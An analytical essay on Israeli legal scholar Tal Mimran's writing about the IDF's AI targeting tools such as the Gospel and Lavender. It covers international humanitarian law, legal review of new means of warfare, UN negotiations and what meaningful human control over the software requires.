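# Tal Mimran on military AI and the law of armed conflict

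## Who Tal Mimran is and which Israeli systems he writes about

Tal Mimran is an Israeli scholar of international law who studies how armies use artificial intelligence (AI). Most of his work on the subject concerns the Israel Defense Forces (IDF) and the software that helps its officers find targets. He asks what international humanitarian law (IHL) requires of that software and of the people who rely on it. IHL, also called the law of armed conflict, governs how the parties to a war may fight, regardless of which side was right to go to war. Mimran first wrote about the IDF's tools in March 2023, seven months before the Hamas-led attack of October 7 and the Gaza war that brought two of those tools, the Gospel and Lavender, to worldwide attention.

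### Career

Mimran wrote his doctorate under Yuval Shany, a professor of international law, according to the Hebrew University of Jerusalem's *Tal Mimran* page. Shany sat on the United Nations Human Rights Committee from 2013 to 2020, according to his entry on the university's *People* page. In 2018 that committee issued the comment on the right to life that Mimran cites when he calls for legal review of new military tools.

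He has also worked at Israel's Ministry of Justice, in the department for international agreements and litigation, and represented the country before UN human rights bodies. He was a legal adviser on reserve duty in the IDF, but his biographies differ on his position. Peres Academic College and an older Hebrew University of Jerusalem profile place him in the army's international law department. The *Dr. Tal Mimran* page of Tachlith, the Israeli policy institute where he is a senior fellow, describes him as an operational legal adviser to the chief of the Southern Command, which is responsible for the Gaza front. Both may be true, since a lawyer from the department could advise a regional command. None of these biographies gives the years.

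The author notes under his dated articles are the best guide to his posts at the Federmann Cyber Security Research Center, in the Hebrew University's law faculty. He was research director in March 2023, a fellow by April 2024 and a research fellow in the winter of 2026. The Center's current profile lists the directorship as a former post and adds "(2014-2024)", but the same sentence covers his time at the university's International Law Forum, so the years may apply to either job or both. Undated pages such as Lawfare's *Tal Mimran* still list him as research director and are probably out of date. His writing on the IDF reflects his own views and those of his co-authors, not the Center's.

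Mimran's military service matters when reading his work, because few academics who write about these tools have advised a commander on operations. He knows from experience how an army lawyer fits into the approval of a strike. This experience shows most where he gives no source. His 2026 article cites newspapers, commentaries and IDF statements for its descriptions of the software, but it has no footnote for the claim that the ultimate decision is made in a "Target Room", where legal advisers, engineers and senior intelligence officers go over suggested targets. Readers have to take his word for that as a former insider, or the IDF's.

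He is also judging an institution he served, and a lawyer who took part in a system of checks has some reason to think well of it. Without the dates of his service, outsiders cannot tell whether he saw the Gospel or Lavender in use. Still, his record is not that of an apologist. In 2016 he and Amichai Cohen wrote a study of Israel's policy of demolishing houses, with a Hebrew title that translates as "cost without benefit" (listed on Sapir's *Dr. Mimran Tal* page). He has also warned of AI errors in targeting that "you can wipe out an entire family based on a mistake" (quoted in DailyAI's *Israel deploys advanced AI onto the battlefield*). His possible partiality matters most when he states facts about IDF practice that outsiders cannot check.

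### His texts on military AI

Five texts carry the argument:

- March 2023, with Lior Weinstein: Articles of War's *The IDF Introduces Artificial Intelligence to the Battlefield* (2023), on a blog of the US military academy at West Point, which calls the IDF's announcements about AI premature.
- December 2023: PKU Financial Review's *How to regulate AI-Influenced Weapons?* (2023), an interview in which Mimran wants a human in every AI-driven operation and doubts that this will be enough.
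- February 2024, with Magda Pacholska, Gal Dahan and Lena Trabucco: Articles of War's *Beyond the Headlines* (2024), a survey of IDF systems that accuses some of the press coverage of misunderstanding them.
- April 2024, with Dahan: Mimran and Dahan (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Battlefield*, respond to the first report on Lavender, less than three weeks old at the time.
- Winter 2026: Mimran (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Israel-Hamas War*, restates the case alone in JUSTICE, a journal of Jewish lawyers and jurists.

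The JUSTICE article appears to be his latest on military AI. The Lieber Institute's *Dr Tal Mimran* page lists no Articles of War posts on the subject after February 2024, and his October 2025 essay with Daphna Canetti and Gal Dor, on The Loop's *Articles by Tal Mimran* page, is about hybrid warfare. So his work does not cover the newer data systems that an IDF colonel described in Ynet's *Seconds that save lives* during the 2026 war with Iran.

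In 2023 Mimran and Weinstein thought that the IDF was engaged in "trial and error" on the battlefield, although they praised it for keeping people in charge. By 2026 Mimran was presenting the army's procedures as an example of how to keep people in charge. The IDF had published much more about those procedures by then, which may explain the change in tone. Publishing the procedures does not show how closely officers followed them in Gaza.

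### The rules, applied to one building

Suppose an analyst proposes a strike on an apartment building because an armed group seems to store rockets in the basement.

The first rule, distinction, requires an attacker to distinguish between civilians and combatants, and between military targets and civilian objects. An apartment building is normally a civilian object. It becomes a lawful target only if its nature, location, purpose or use makes an effective contribution to military action, and if destroying it would bring a definite military advantage. Storing rockets is such a use. If an armed group moved its rockets out last week and has no plans to return, the building is civilian again, and an analyst working from last month's data will misclassify it. Among people, the attacker may target combatants, members of an organised armed group and civilians who are taking a direct part in the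 fighting.

The definition of a lawful target comes from Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty supplementing the Geneva Conventions. Israel is not a party to the treaty but accepts this definition as customary law, which binds states without their signing anything, as the American military lawyer Michael Schmitt explains in *The Gospel, Lavender, and the Law of Armed Conflict* (Articles of War, 2024).

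If the rockets are there and thirty civilians live upstairs, the attacker must apply the rule of proportionality, which forbids a strike if the expected harm to civilians and their property would be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage. The law gives no formula for this, so a commander has to weigh the rockets, whether a few old ones or a large stock ready for launch, against the harm to the people in the building.

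The duty of precautions applies throughout. Those who plan the attack must do everything feasible to verify that the building is what the analyst thinks it is, and must take constant care to spare civilians. Here that could mean getting a fresh image of the basement, waiting until the residents are out, warning them, or choosing a smaller bomb. Schmitt adds that planners who know which part of a building the enemy uses can pick a weapon that spares the rest.

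Software that helps find targets bears most directly on distinction and the duty to verify. Schmitt thinks the Gospel and Lavender can help an army obey both rules because they bring scattered intelligence to analysts' attention, but he notes that neither tool estimates civilian harm. The International Committee of the Red Cross is more pessimistic about new military technologies in general, and writes in its *Frequently asked questions* (2026) that they "often increase risks" for civilians.

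### Decision support and autonomous weapons

A decision-support system analyses data and makes suggestions to the person who decides. The US Department of Defense defines lethal autonomous weapons as systems that "select and engage targets" without further human intervention, as quoted in The Regulatory Review's *Regulating Wartime Artificial Intelligence* (2024). In the example, a decision-support system would put the building's address on the analyst's screen, whereas an autonomous weapon would find the building and hit it.

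In Articles of War, Mimran, Pacholska, Dahan and Trabucco count only two of the Israeli systems they survey as autonomous weapons, the air defence systems Iron Dome and David's Sling. In their view, the Gospel is "neither a weapon nor a decision-making system", since commanders may disregard its suggestions. This classification puts the Gospel outside the main UN talks in this field, which deal only with autonomous weapons. Mimran instead finds a legal check in the review that Additional Protocol I requires for new means of warfare as well as for weapons.

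The line between autonomous weapons and software that only makes suggestions is less firm in practice. The legal scholar Mark Klamberg points out, in work summarised by The Regulatory Review, that people control, supervise or develop even autonomous weapons. He would rather see states regulate AI in command and control. And if an officer approves every suggestion without looking, the software has in effect made the decision, whatever it is called. Press reports allege that Lavender was used in something close to this way.

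### What the four systems do

Mimran also writes about missile defence, border surveillance and battlefield alerts, but the legal dispute centres on tools that contribute to attacks. The IDF has explained two of these tools, the Gospel and Lavender, at length. Public information about the others comes from officials' statements to reporters, company information and commentary.

Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence branch, developed the Gospel (*Habsora* in Hebrew), according to IDF web posts cited in OPB's *Israel is using an AI system to find targets in Gaza* (2023). The IDF (2024) confirms that it first used the system operationally in 2021. The Gospel combines data from separate datasets and suggests that an analyst look more closely at physical objects that are more likely to belong to an armed group's military effort. The analyst must then independently examine the basis for the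 suggestion, and an authorised intelligence officer must approve the result. The army says the claim that the system selects targets autonomously is "completely false".

The press account is much harsher. In November 2023, the magazine +972 and its Hebrew partner Local Call reported that the Gospel was automatically recommending attacks on private homes where suspected militants lived, and they described the IDF's operations as a "mass assassination factory". The two accounts are closer than they sound on what the software recommends, because a home is a physical object, but they disagree about what people did with the recommendations.

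The disagreement over Lavender extends to what the software does. Both sides accept that it holds data on suspected members of Hamas and of Islamic Jihad, a smaller armed group in Gaza. The IDF calls it a "general-purpose database" that organises and cross-references existing intelligence, and denies that it is a list of operatives whom the army may attack. Three people familiar with the systems told The Washington Post that Lavender gave each person a score for how likely he was to be a member, and The Jerusalem Post repeated their account. They said that sharing a WhatsApp group with a known militant could raise the score, as could frequent changes of address or phone number.

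The distinction matters because a database returns what analysts entered, while a score is a new inference that can be wrong about a man even when every entry about him is right. A correct record that he often changed address, for example, could mislead, because people in a war zone move a lot. The same sources described the Gospel as an umbrella system that took in estimates from the various algorithms, which is hard to reconcile with the IDF's description of it as a tool for finding objects.

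Mimran's description of Lavender has changed. In April 2024, Mimran and Dahan drew on +972's report to describe it as an AI system that marks suspected operatives as potential targets. In 2026, Mimran calls it one of the most controversial systems, then defines it in words the IDF published in June 2024. He does not discuss the scores.

Fire Factory plans air raids. According to Bloomberg Law's *Israel Quietly Puts AI Systems at Center of Military Operations* (2023), which draws on Israeli officials, it uses data about targets the military has already approved to calculate munition loads, assign the targets to aircraft and drones, and propose a schedule. The Japan Times (2023) adds in its version of the story that people vet the individual targets and the raid plans. Mimran's two texts from 2024 broadly agree with this account. In the 2023 interview and in JUSTICE, however, he says Fire Factory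 identifies or proposes targets, which is a different task with different legal risks. Proposing targets can lead to errors of distinction, whereas matching bombs to approved targets bears on proportionality and precautions, because the size of the bomb and the hour of the strike strongly affect how many civilians die. Bloomberg's version is more specific and closer to its source, so it is probably safer to rely on.

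The IDF's use of Fire Weaver is less certain than its use of the other three systems. The Israeli company Rafael developed Fire Weaver to link sensors that spot a target with weapons in the field. It selects the best-placed shooter by location, line of sight, effectiveness and available ammunition, so it works much closer to the moment of firing than the Gospel does. Mimran and Dahan listed it in 2024 among the tools that the IDF deploys, but two years later Mimran discusses what would follow "if" the IDF deploys systems like it.

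### The figure of 200 targets

Both 2024 texts say that an Israeli AI tool generated 200 "military target options" and that it does in seconds what would have taken analysts weeks, but they place the 200 in different wars. The February piece in Articles of War says the tool generated them during Iron Swords, Israel's name for the war that began in October 2023. In April, Mimran and Dahan gave the same figure for Guardian of the Walls, the Gaza operation of May 2021, and named the tool as the Gospel. The sentences are otherwise nearly identical, and the later version looks like an unannounced correction.

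The 2021 date is very likely right. A Unit 8200 colonel told a conference at Tel Aviv University that new digital methods "helped produce 200 new target assets" during that ten-day operation, according to The Jerusalem Post's *IDF Unit 8200 commander reveals cyber use to target Hamas commander*. But the colonel credited digital methods in general, and his example was the targeting of Hamas commanders, whereas the IDF says the Gospel points analysts to objects. "Helped produce" is also a weaker claim than "generated". The number is therefore poor evidence of what the Gospel alone could do in 2021, and no evidence of its pace in the war that began in 2023. Mimran leaves the number out of the JUSTICE article.

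## Whether AI targeting tools need legal review before use

One recommendation recurs in all five of Mimran's texts on military AI: an army should check whether a new AI targeting tool is lawful before using it. His model is Article 36 of Additional Protocol I. Whenever a party to the protocol studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon, means or method of warfare, it must determine whether international law would prohibit its use "in some or all circumstances". Mimran's reasoning runs roughly as follows:

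1. International law limits the weapons, means and methods that a state may use in war.
2. "Means of warfare" covers more than weapons. It includes systems that facilitate military operations.
3. The Gospel and similar tools facilitate military operations.
4. So a state should review them before it uses them.

Hardly anyone disputes Mimran's premise that unlawful means of warfare are banned. But the ban does not by itself establish his conclusion that an army must hold a formal inquiry before using a tool. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I imposes that duty on the more than 170 states that are parties to the protocol, but Israel is not one of them.

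### Whether Israel has a duty to review

Article 36 would still bind Israel if it were customary law, as the definition of a lawful target is. But Mimran, Pacholska, Dahan and Trabucco concede in their February 2024 piece for Articles of War that its customary status "remains doubtful". Mimran usually cites the United States as a state that reviews weapons without being a party to the protocol, but this example gives his argument little support. The Pentagon introduced its reviews in 1974, three years before the protocol existed, and its policy covers weapons and weapon systems, not everything that facilitates an operation. The American example shows that a powerful army can tolerate legal reviews, but not that the US thinks the law obliges it to review a tool like the Gospel.

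Mimran also writes incorrectly in his 2026 article that neither Israel nor the United States signed the protocol. The US signed it on 12 December 1977 but never ratified it. In March 2023, Mimran and Weinstein had correctly written only that the US was not a party. The error does not affect the argument, because the protocol does not require the review of a state that has signed but not ratified it.

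Mimran's second basis for a duty of legal review is General Comment 36, in which the UN Human Rights Committee interprets the right to life under the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights. The committee said that protecting this right calls for preventive measures, including legal review of new weapons and means of warfare. Mimran and Weinstein considered the comment relevant to Israel because Israel is a party to the covenant. General comments do not bind states, though, and the February 2024 paper describes this one as a suggested interpretation that drew some controversy. The paper adds that Israel is hesitant about applying human rights law alongside IHL in armed conflict, so Israel is least likely to accept the comment in armed conflict, where it uses the Gospel.

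Mimran and Weinstein briefly make a better argument in their March 2023 piece in Articles of War. In their view, states outside the protocol still have to obey the substantive limits on how they fight, so they should review new tools to avoid breaking those limits. For example, armies have a duty to verify targets, and an army that does not know how often its software points to civilian buildings cannot judge how much checking each suggestion needs.

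This establishes that Israel has a duty to know its tools, but probably not that it must make the formal determination Article 36 requires. An army could reply that it later examines every target thoroughly, whatever the software suggested. Mimran's recommendation is therefore strong as policy but unproven as a legal obligation on Israel. His wording is mostly consistent with this, since he writes that the tools "invite" a review or "ought to" undergo one.

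### Whether the Gospel is a means of warfare

Additional Protocol I does not define "means of warfare", so what Mimran and his co-authors conclude about legal review depends heavily on the definition they choose. In February 2024 they defined weapons as offensive capabilities that can injure people or damage objects. They defined means of warfare more broadly, to include the equipment, systems and platforms that armies use to facilitate military operations, and methods of warfare as strategies, practices and tactics.

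Taken literally, this definition of means is too wide. Trucks, radios and weather forecasts all facilitate military operations, and no army's lawyers could review them all. An example from the four co-authors suggests a sensible limit. They count a surveillance system as a means if it can collect information about potential targets. On that reading, a system needs review when its output informs decisions about whom or what to attack.

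The Gospel clearly meets this test. Lavender does too, even if it is only the database the IDF describes, because its cross-referenced intelligence on suspected members of an armed group informs the same decisions. Calling the system a database does not exempt an army from the review, though whether Lavender also scores people affects what a reviewer would need to examine.

Mimran's list of tools that need review has varied. In the February 2024 piece he names the Gospel and Legion-X, a platform made by the Israeli company Elbit for controlling several unmanned vehicles at once. Two months later Mimran and Dahan listed the Gospel, Fire Factory, Fire Weaver and Lavender. In the 2026 article Mimran gives only Fire Factory and the Gospel as examples. He does not explain why he left out Lavender, the most controversial of the tools listed earlier.

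This classification is also in some tension with Mimran's defence of the IDF. He stresses that the army uses the Gospel and Lavender only to gather intelligence, early in the targeting process. A tool used at that stage can still be a means of warfare, but the more he emphasises its distance from the attack, the more easily an army can argue that the software is an ordinary intelligence aid and needs no special review.

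### The criticism of March 2023

Mimran and Weinstein were reacting to press interviews in which IDF officers announced that the army was using AI. They thought the excitement over ChatGPT might have influenced the timing, and that the announcements had some deterrent value. They still called the announcements premature because, in their view, the tools required a legal review and the IDF seemed to be relying on trial and error instead.

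They asked how an army can justify trusting a tool when lives are at stake if nobody can fully explain why it reached its conclusion, and who bears responsibility if an attack that began with the software seriously harms civilians. They also asked whether Israel was using the tools against a technologically advanced enemy such as Iran or in managing the West Bank. They warned that Israel's openness would invite other states to use such tools against it, and would justify their doing so. The claim about justification goes too far, since the lawfulness of a tool does not depend on who used one first.

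The evidence for trial and error was thin. Mimran and Weinstein relied on press interviews, and the IDF's silence did not prove that its lawyers had not looked at the software, because Article 36 does not require even the protocol's parties to publish their reviews. They wrote "it seems," which allowed for this possibility.

Mimran's later texts are gentler. In February 2024, during the Gaza war, he and his co-authors criticized the press most sharply and presented legal review as a first step for the future. That April, Mimran and Dahan called review "a must" but found no direct breach. In 2026, Mimran noted briefly that Israel, unlike the US, had not used review procedures, but he did not criticize this.

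That is odd, because he criticised the IDF in 2023 for the apparent lack of a review. If he still believes there was none, his criticism should have become stronger after two years of war in Gaza. His footnote for the comparison cites a Red Cross journal article from 2002, which cannot show how the IDF treated software it first used in 2021.

Mimran does expect more of a review in the 2026 article than in the earlier texts. He wants military AI to give explanations that people can understand, and armies to look for bias during development and after deployment. He also makes the fair point that a review might conclude that AI helps commanders obey the law, which is a useful corrective to the idea that lawyers would hold a review only to stop something.

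### The three stages, applied to the Gospel

Mimran and Dahan give the fullest account of what a reviewer would do. They divide the review into three stages.

The reviewer first asks whether a treaty or customary rule specifically bans or restricts the means of warfare. Chemical weapons would fail this test. No treaty specifically bans military AI, and Mimran and Dahan see no customary ban either, so Israel's Gospel targeting system passes. It still passes as of late 2026.

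Next, the reviewer asks whether using the system might break the general prohibitions, which apply to all means of warfare. For a weapon, the reviewer would ask, for example, whether soldiers can aim it at a military target or whether it would severely damage the environment. Mimran and Dahan conclude that tools like the Gospel and Fire Factory do not directly infringe any prohibition, because they "merely support decision-making processes".

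This is the weakest step in the review. A program that picked buildings at random and showed them to an analyst as suggested targets would pass, because it too would only support a decision. No decision-support system can fail this test, so an army learns nothing from it about the system it is about to adopt.

In defence of Mimran and Dahan, the law regulates attacks, which people carry out. Reviewers also usually judge a weapon by its intended use, not by every way a soldier could misuse it. If analysts examine each suggestion independently, the Gospel's intended use is probably lawful. But its lawfulness would then depend entirely on the procedures around the software, so a reviewer would have to examine those procedures instead of taking them as given.

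Mimran and Weinstein had set a harder test in 2023, when they wanted a review to verify whether the tools were indiscriminate or caused disproportionate harm to civilians. That test can be applied to software even though software has no blast radius. In the case of the apartment building with rockets in its basement, a reviewer could ask whether the analyst's screen shows when someone last saw the rockets, how often analysts look into a suggestion and find an ordinary civilian building, and whether the errors cluster in certain neighbourhoods. With the answers, the reviewer could approve the Gospel for directing analysts' attention and forbid any attack that rests on its suggestion alone. That would fit the wording of Article 36, which covers use in "some" circumstances as well as in all.

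Mimran and Dahan also name only the Gospel and Fire Factory when they clear the tools at this stage, although they had just listed Lavender and Fire Weaver as needing review. The last two are the harder cases because Lavender deals with people and Fire Weaver picks the shooter.

**The Martens clause.** Finally, the reviewer considers "the principles of humanity" and "the dictates of public conscience". These phrases come from a clause that the Russian diplomat Friedrich Martens proposed in 1899 to protect people in situations that no treaty covers. Mimran and Dahan cite the International Court of Justice's 1996 opinion on nuclear weapons, which endorsed the clause, but they misquote it. The court called the clause an effective means of addressing the rapid "evolution" of military technology, but they write "evaluation". The judges meant that the clause helps the law keep up with new technology,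 not that it is a quick way to assess a new weapon.

From this stage of the review, Mimran and Dahan suggest a ban on AI systems that make decisions without human input. For the IDF's tools, they want approval by a separate authority in the chain of command and an examination in the target room, "without exceptions". States and scholars disagree about whether the Martens clause can prohibit anything by itself, so it is a weak basis for a ban. But as conditions for using the Gospel, the demands for approval and examination are the most practical part of the review. Mimran and Dahan do not say whether a tool's legal approval should lapse if an army stops meeting these conditions.

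### When the use changes after the review

That omission matters because the way an army uses software can change quickly. Suppose IDF lawyers had approved the Gospel in 2021 on the understanding that an analyst would examine every suggestion independently. A later update could change what the system suggests. Commanders could also ask for more targets per day, or shorten the checks without changing the software, as press reports allege the IDF did after October 7. A review of the design alone would miss the shortened checks.

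Mimran recognizes that one early check is not enough. He and his co-authors wrote in February 2024 that states will need a mix of tools during planning, design and deployment, and afterwards. They do not say what should trigger a new review.

They define methods of warfare to include practices and specific tactics, and Article 36 covers new methods as well as new means. An army that moves from examining each suggestion independently to approving them almost automatically has arguably adopted a new method, which a party to the protocol would have to review even though the software is the same. Mimran does not draw this conclusion, but it would make his proposal much more useful, because the gravest allegations about the Israeli tools concern how officers used them.

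Someone inside the army would still have to report the change to the lawyers. In wartime, the commanders who relaxed the checks would have little reason to report it.

### Export controls, privacy by design and companies

Mimran treats legal review as the main safeguard but discusses several others, including export control, which he acknowledges has weaknesses. In the PKU Financial Review interview he pointed out that a state may be both the regulator of a technology and its customer. The main international scheme, the Wassenaar Arrangement, is not a binding treaty and leaves a lot of room for domestic interests. Definitions are also difficult, since broad ones burden private industry and narrow ones miss things. In 2026 he added that software, unlike a physical weapon, can be in many places at once, and that a company such as NSO, the maker of the Pegasus spyware, falls under the export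 rules of several countries.

Export rules would apply to the Gospel only if Israel sold or transferred it, because Unit 8200 built it for the IDF's own use. These rules matter more for Fire Weaver and Legion-X, which come from companies.

In 2022, Mimran and Yuval Shany wrote about privacy by design for military technology, an approach in which engineers build limits on personal data into a system from the start. It suits Lavender better than the Gospel, since Lavender holds information about individuals. Engineers could restrict which data the system takes in and how long it keeps them. But intelligence services value such a system because it combines so much personal data, so they would have a strong reason to resist those limits.

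Mimran is also concerned with companies, and in a 2025 article on Microsoft's role in Ukraine he discusses international corporations as new holders of duties under international law. However, he and Dahan reject criminal liability for designers, arguing that the commander makes the final decision. They ask that designers understand how a system's limits may affect its use.

### What the UN talks cover

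National review matters more to Mimran because he sees little prospect of new international rules. The main UN talks, held under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, cover autonomous weapons. In February 2024 Mimran and his co-authors objected that these talks leave out most of the Israeli systems they had surveyed. A treaty banning every weapon that attacks without human intervention would not affect the Gospel.

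Those talks have since produced very little. The convention's parties met in Geneva in November 2026 and agreed to "elaborate" a possible accord on autonomous weapons by 2028, without committing to binding rules, according to Associated Press' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). Decisions require consensus, so a single state can block them. Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, reports that a draft from about two in the morning still contained the words "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions", and that both were gone by half past three because Russia objected. Løvold works for Lex International, an advocacy group that was unhappy with the result, but his account of the outcome matches the news agency's.

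The February 2024 objection now only partly applies to the UN as a whole. Klare (2026), in *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain*, reports that states discussed targeting and decision-support systems in Geneva in June 2026, at the first UN meeting on military AI in general. They considered measures ranging from a binding ban on AI in targeting to voluntary exchanges of information, but agreed on none. Russia rejected any binding measure, and the US did not attend. Most states nevertheless wanted a permanent UN process on military AI, according to Just Security's *AI in the Military Domain*.

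A committee of the UN General Assembly took a small step in that direction on 30 October 2026. *UN to use Seoul-led resolution on AI in military for third year* (Nguyen, 2026) reports that the committee adopted, with 171 states in favour, a resolution that provides for a "structured dialogue" on responsible military use of AI. A dialogue does not oblige states to carry out legal reviews. This UN initiative is the one most likely to cover the Israeli tools Mimran writes about, but Israel voted against the previous year's resolution, as did the United States, Russia, North Korea and Burundi, according to *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* (Klare, 2025).

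Mimran and Dahan had put their hopes in two voluntary initiatives outside the UN: the REAIM international summits on responsible military AI and a political declaration led by the United States. Ermert (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, reports that only 35 of 80 states signed the recommendations at the third REAIM summit, in Spain in February 2026. Kenya plans to host the next summit in April 2027. Just Security reports that the US has suspended its work on the declaration, although many like-minded states had supported it.

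## Why a human must decide, and what the human must understand

Even a thorough legal review could approve a tool like the Gospel only on the condition that a person checks its suggestions. Mimran argues that the law itself requires this check, and he also wants it for practical reasons. His view of what that person must understand has changed more than once.

### The reasonable military commander

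Under IHL, lawyers measure an attack against what a reasonable military commander would have done. Mimran and Dahan argued in April 2024 that this commander is a human being, judged by standards that do not fit a computer. They concluded that there is "no legal justification" for an AI system that targets individuals without any human involvement, but qualified this with "it seems" and "as of today". In 2026 Mimran dropped both qualifiers and extended the claim to objects.

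The premise is right as a description of the law's history. Mimran cites, as authority for the standard, a committee that reviewed NATO's 1999 bombing of Yugoslavia for the prosecutor of a UN war crimes tribunal. The committee had to decide whose values count when someone weighs military advantage against civilian deaths, since a human rights lawyer and a combat officer would weigh them differently. It chose the reasonable military commander. The committee took for granted that a person would decide, and was not choosing between a person and a machine.

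But a standard for judging decisions does not imply that only a person may make them. Courts ask what a reasonable driver would have done, and that alone does not outlaw driverless cars. States also do not usually need a legal justification for conduct that no rule forbids, so Mimran has to point to a rule against letting a machine decide.

The American law professor Eric Talbot Jensen denies that the law requires a human to decide. Jensen (2020), in *Autonomy and Precautions in the Law of Armed Conflict*, examines the duty of precautions, where such a requirement would be easiest to find because the treaty text addresses "those who plan or decide upon an attack". He argues that the text requires an analysis, which a machine may one day carry out as well as a person or better. On his reading, those who plan or decide include the officer who sends an autonomous weapon into battle, so a human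 is responsible even if no human picked the target. Wood (2025) takes a similar view of the principle of distinction. He thinks it limits when and where armies may use autonomous weapons but cannot support a blanket ban.

The International Committee of the Red Cross reads the same rules the other way. It says they require the people who plan, decide on and carry out attacks to make judgements about the particular situation, and that decision-support systems too must leave people able to do so. Jensen quotes another argument from the computer scientist Suresh Venkatasubramanian, who wrote in 2019 that the law's terms may be vague by design, so that others can challenge a commander afterwards and the commander has to defend the choice from experience. He doubted that a machine could learn such terms, because it would need precise labels that can hardly exist. AI models have since become much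 better with vague language, which weakens his point about labels but not his point about commanders having to defend their choices.

States disagree too. Greece and Germany think the law requires some human control over the choice of targets, while the Pentagon's general counsel told an IDF conference in 2019 that human control should not be "an end in itself". Israeli industry makes the Harpy, a munition that circles over an area and attacks enemy radars that match its settings. Mimran and his co-authors also class Iron Dome as an autonomous weapon. Under Mimran's 2026 wording, which covers objects, both systems seem unacceptable unless launching or supervising them counts as human involvement, and if launching counts, his argument excludes very few weapons.

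So his claim is defensible, but the question is still disputed and he states his position too firmly. The dispute matters less for the Gospel than it seems, because even on Jensen's view someone or something must complete the legal analysis, and the IDF does not say that the Gospel completes it.

### Accuracy, legitimacy, accountability and dignity

Since December 2023 Mimran has given the same three practical reasons for keeping a human involved: fewer errors, more public trust, and someone to hold accountable. In 2026 he added that "some believe" a decision made without humans infringes human dignity, but he does not say whether he agrees.

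The claim about errors relies on human ability, and Heller (2023), in *The Concept of "the Human" in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons*, thinks that reliance is misplaced. He argues that critics of autonomous weapons compare them with a soldier who sees accurately, reasons calmly and keeps anger in check. Decades of psychological research suggest that no such soldier exists, least of all in combat. The 1988 downing of an Iranian airliner supports his argument. According to *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026), the American warship USS Vincennes shot down the plane, killing 290 people, after its crew rejected the combat system's correct identification of it as civilian.

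Mimran's co-authored February 2024 piece in Articles of War comes close to Heller's view. It dismisses "glorifying human attributes as a counterweight to the demonized machines" as disconnected from reality, a few lines after listing the reasons to keep a human involved. The two positions are consistent if the human is there to catch the machine's errors and need not be the better judge.

Bo (2025), in *Countering the “Humans vs. AWS” Narrative and the Inevitable Accountability Gaps*, objects to treating people and machines as competitors. Tools like the Gospel shape what people look at and choose, so she wants to study the errors they make together. That seems right for decision-support systems, because an analyst who is excellent alone may do badly with a tool that sends her 50 suggestions a day.

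Public trust is the weakest of the three reasons for having a human decide, because an army can earn it just by appearing to keep humans in control. An officer's signature may reassure people even if the officer didn't read the file.

Accountability is stronger, since investigators can at least question a person. But war crimes generally require intent or knowledge, as Bo notes, so an officer who honestly trusted a wrong suggestion would probably not be guilty of one. Mimran and his co-authors conceded in February 2024 that accountability for battlefield mistakes is "virtually nonexistent" with or without advanced technology. Heller concludes that autonomous weapons make little difference to accountability. Bo replies that nobody should accept the existing gap as inevitable.

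If a machine were more accurate than any officer, dignity would be the only reason left to require a human decision. Mimran's case for a human would then rest heavily on the dignity argument, which he only reports.

### One suggested building

With a human in the loop, a system cannot act until a person decides. Critics want more, which they usually call meaningful human control. Heather Roff and Richard Moyes, two researchers whom Jensen quotes, say that pressing a fire button on a computer's cue "without cognitive clarity or awareness" is not control in any real sense. The term has no agreed definition, but *Command Responsibility* (2021) borrows one from the law on commanders' responsibility for their troops. Under that definition, commanders must, among other things, be able to limit where and when an autonomous weapon operates and to investigate effectively if it does something unexpected.

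The apartment building with rockets in its basement illustrates the difference. Suppose the software suggests the building to an analyst as a probable rocket store, based on vans that came at night, a known militant's phone that connected nearby, and a three-week-old image. She has an hour to check the suggestion.

**The black-box problem.** If the operator's screen shows only an address and a score, she cannot tell which of these facts affected the score. She may spend the hour confirming that vans came at night and think she has found independent support, when the software had already counted the vans. Wolf (2025), in *Applying Precautions in Target Verification with AI Decision Support Systems*, distinguishes two kinds of check. In the first, the operator reviews the proposal and some of the data behind it and asks "Does this look right?" In the second, she tests the proposal against something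 the system has not used, such as a fresh image or a report from someone who has been in the basement. Wolf doubts that a person could retrace every step the system took to reach its answer, especially in the time military operations usually allow.

The IDF answers, according to Mimran and Dahan, that the Gospel gives analysts understandable information on which each recommendation is based. That would help a good deal, because she would at least see the vans. But a list of inputs would not show her how the software combined them, so she might never learn that it would not have suggested the building without the phone signal.

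**Automation bias.** Suppose she sees everything, and the software's last 40 suggestions were right. The vans could be delivering bread, but she concludes that they are carrying rockets because the software has already suggested it. A good record can make this error more likely. A 2016 review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera, cited by Kahn and colleagues, found that people made more such errors with consistently accurate automation than with automation of varying accuracy.

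Two analysts can both be in the loop and sign every file, yet differ in how many mistakes they catch. In a hypothetical case, if the software suggests 100 buildings and ten are ordinary homes, one analyst might catch eight of the homes and leave two on the list, while the other catches two and leaves eight.

The software's opacity also causes problems after a strike. If the residents die and there were no rockets, investigators will ask why the army thought there were. The analyst can say only that the software suggested the building and that it looked right. Investigators then cannot tell whether the old image, the phone signal or her carelessness caused the error, so they cannot assign responsibility or prevent the same error from happening again. Mimran and Dahan warn of both consequences. An army could reduce the problem by keeping a record of each suggestion that includes the data, the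 software version and the analyst's reasons, even if nobody can fully explain the software.

### From a second approval to training

In December 2023 Mimran told PKU Financial Review that human oversight "might not be sufficient", because the black box "prevents any possibility of oversight or justification". Taken literally, this would rule out using any opaque tool for attacks, even with human approval. He did not draw that conclusion, and his later proposals assume that oversight can work.

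The first was separate approval by another authority, which he and Dahan demanded without exceptions in April 2024. How much a second approval adds depends on what the second officer looks at. If two reviewers each miss one error in five and work independently, both will miss only one in 25. If the second reads the first one's file, with the same suggestion at the top, the share of errors both miss could stay close to one in five. Mimran and Dahan include legal advisers and other experts, who may notice different things, but they do not ask anyone to consult fresh evidence. They also want explanations for operators, and training in the technical, ethical and legal sides of the system.

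By 2026 Mimran was more specific about what commanders should learn. He wanted them to have a functional understanding of which data a system uses, how it weights them and where it is vulnerable, and called this "a good start". Armies would teach it with simulations in which commanders learn to spot anomalies, and support it with procedures and a habit of using the systems critically.

This addresses much of his 2023 worry. An analyst can know where the software tends to go wrong without retracing how it reached a result. If she knows that it often works from old images, for example, she will ask for a new one first.

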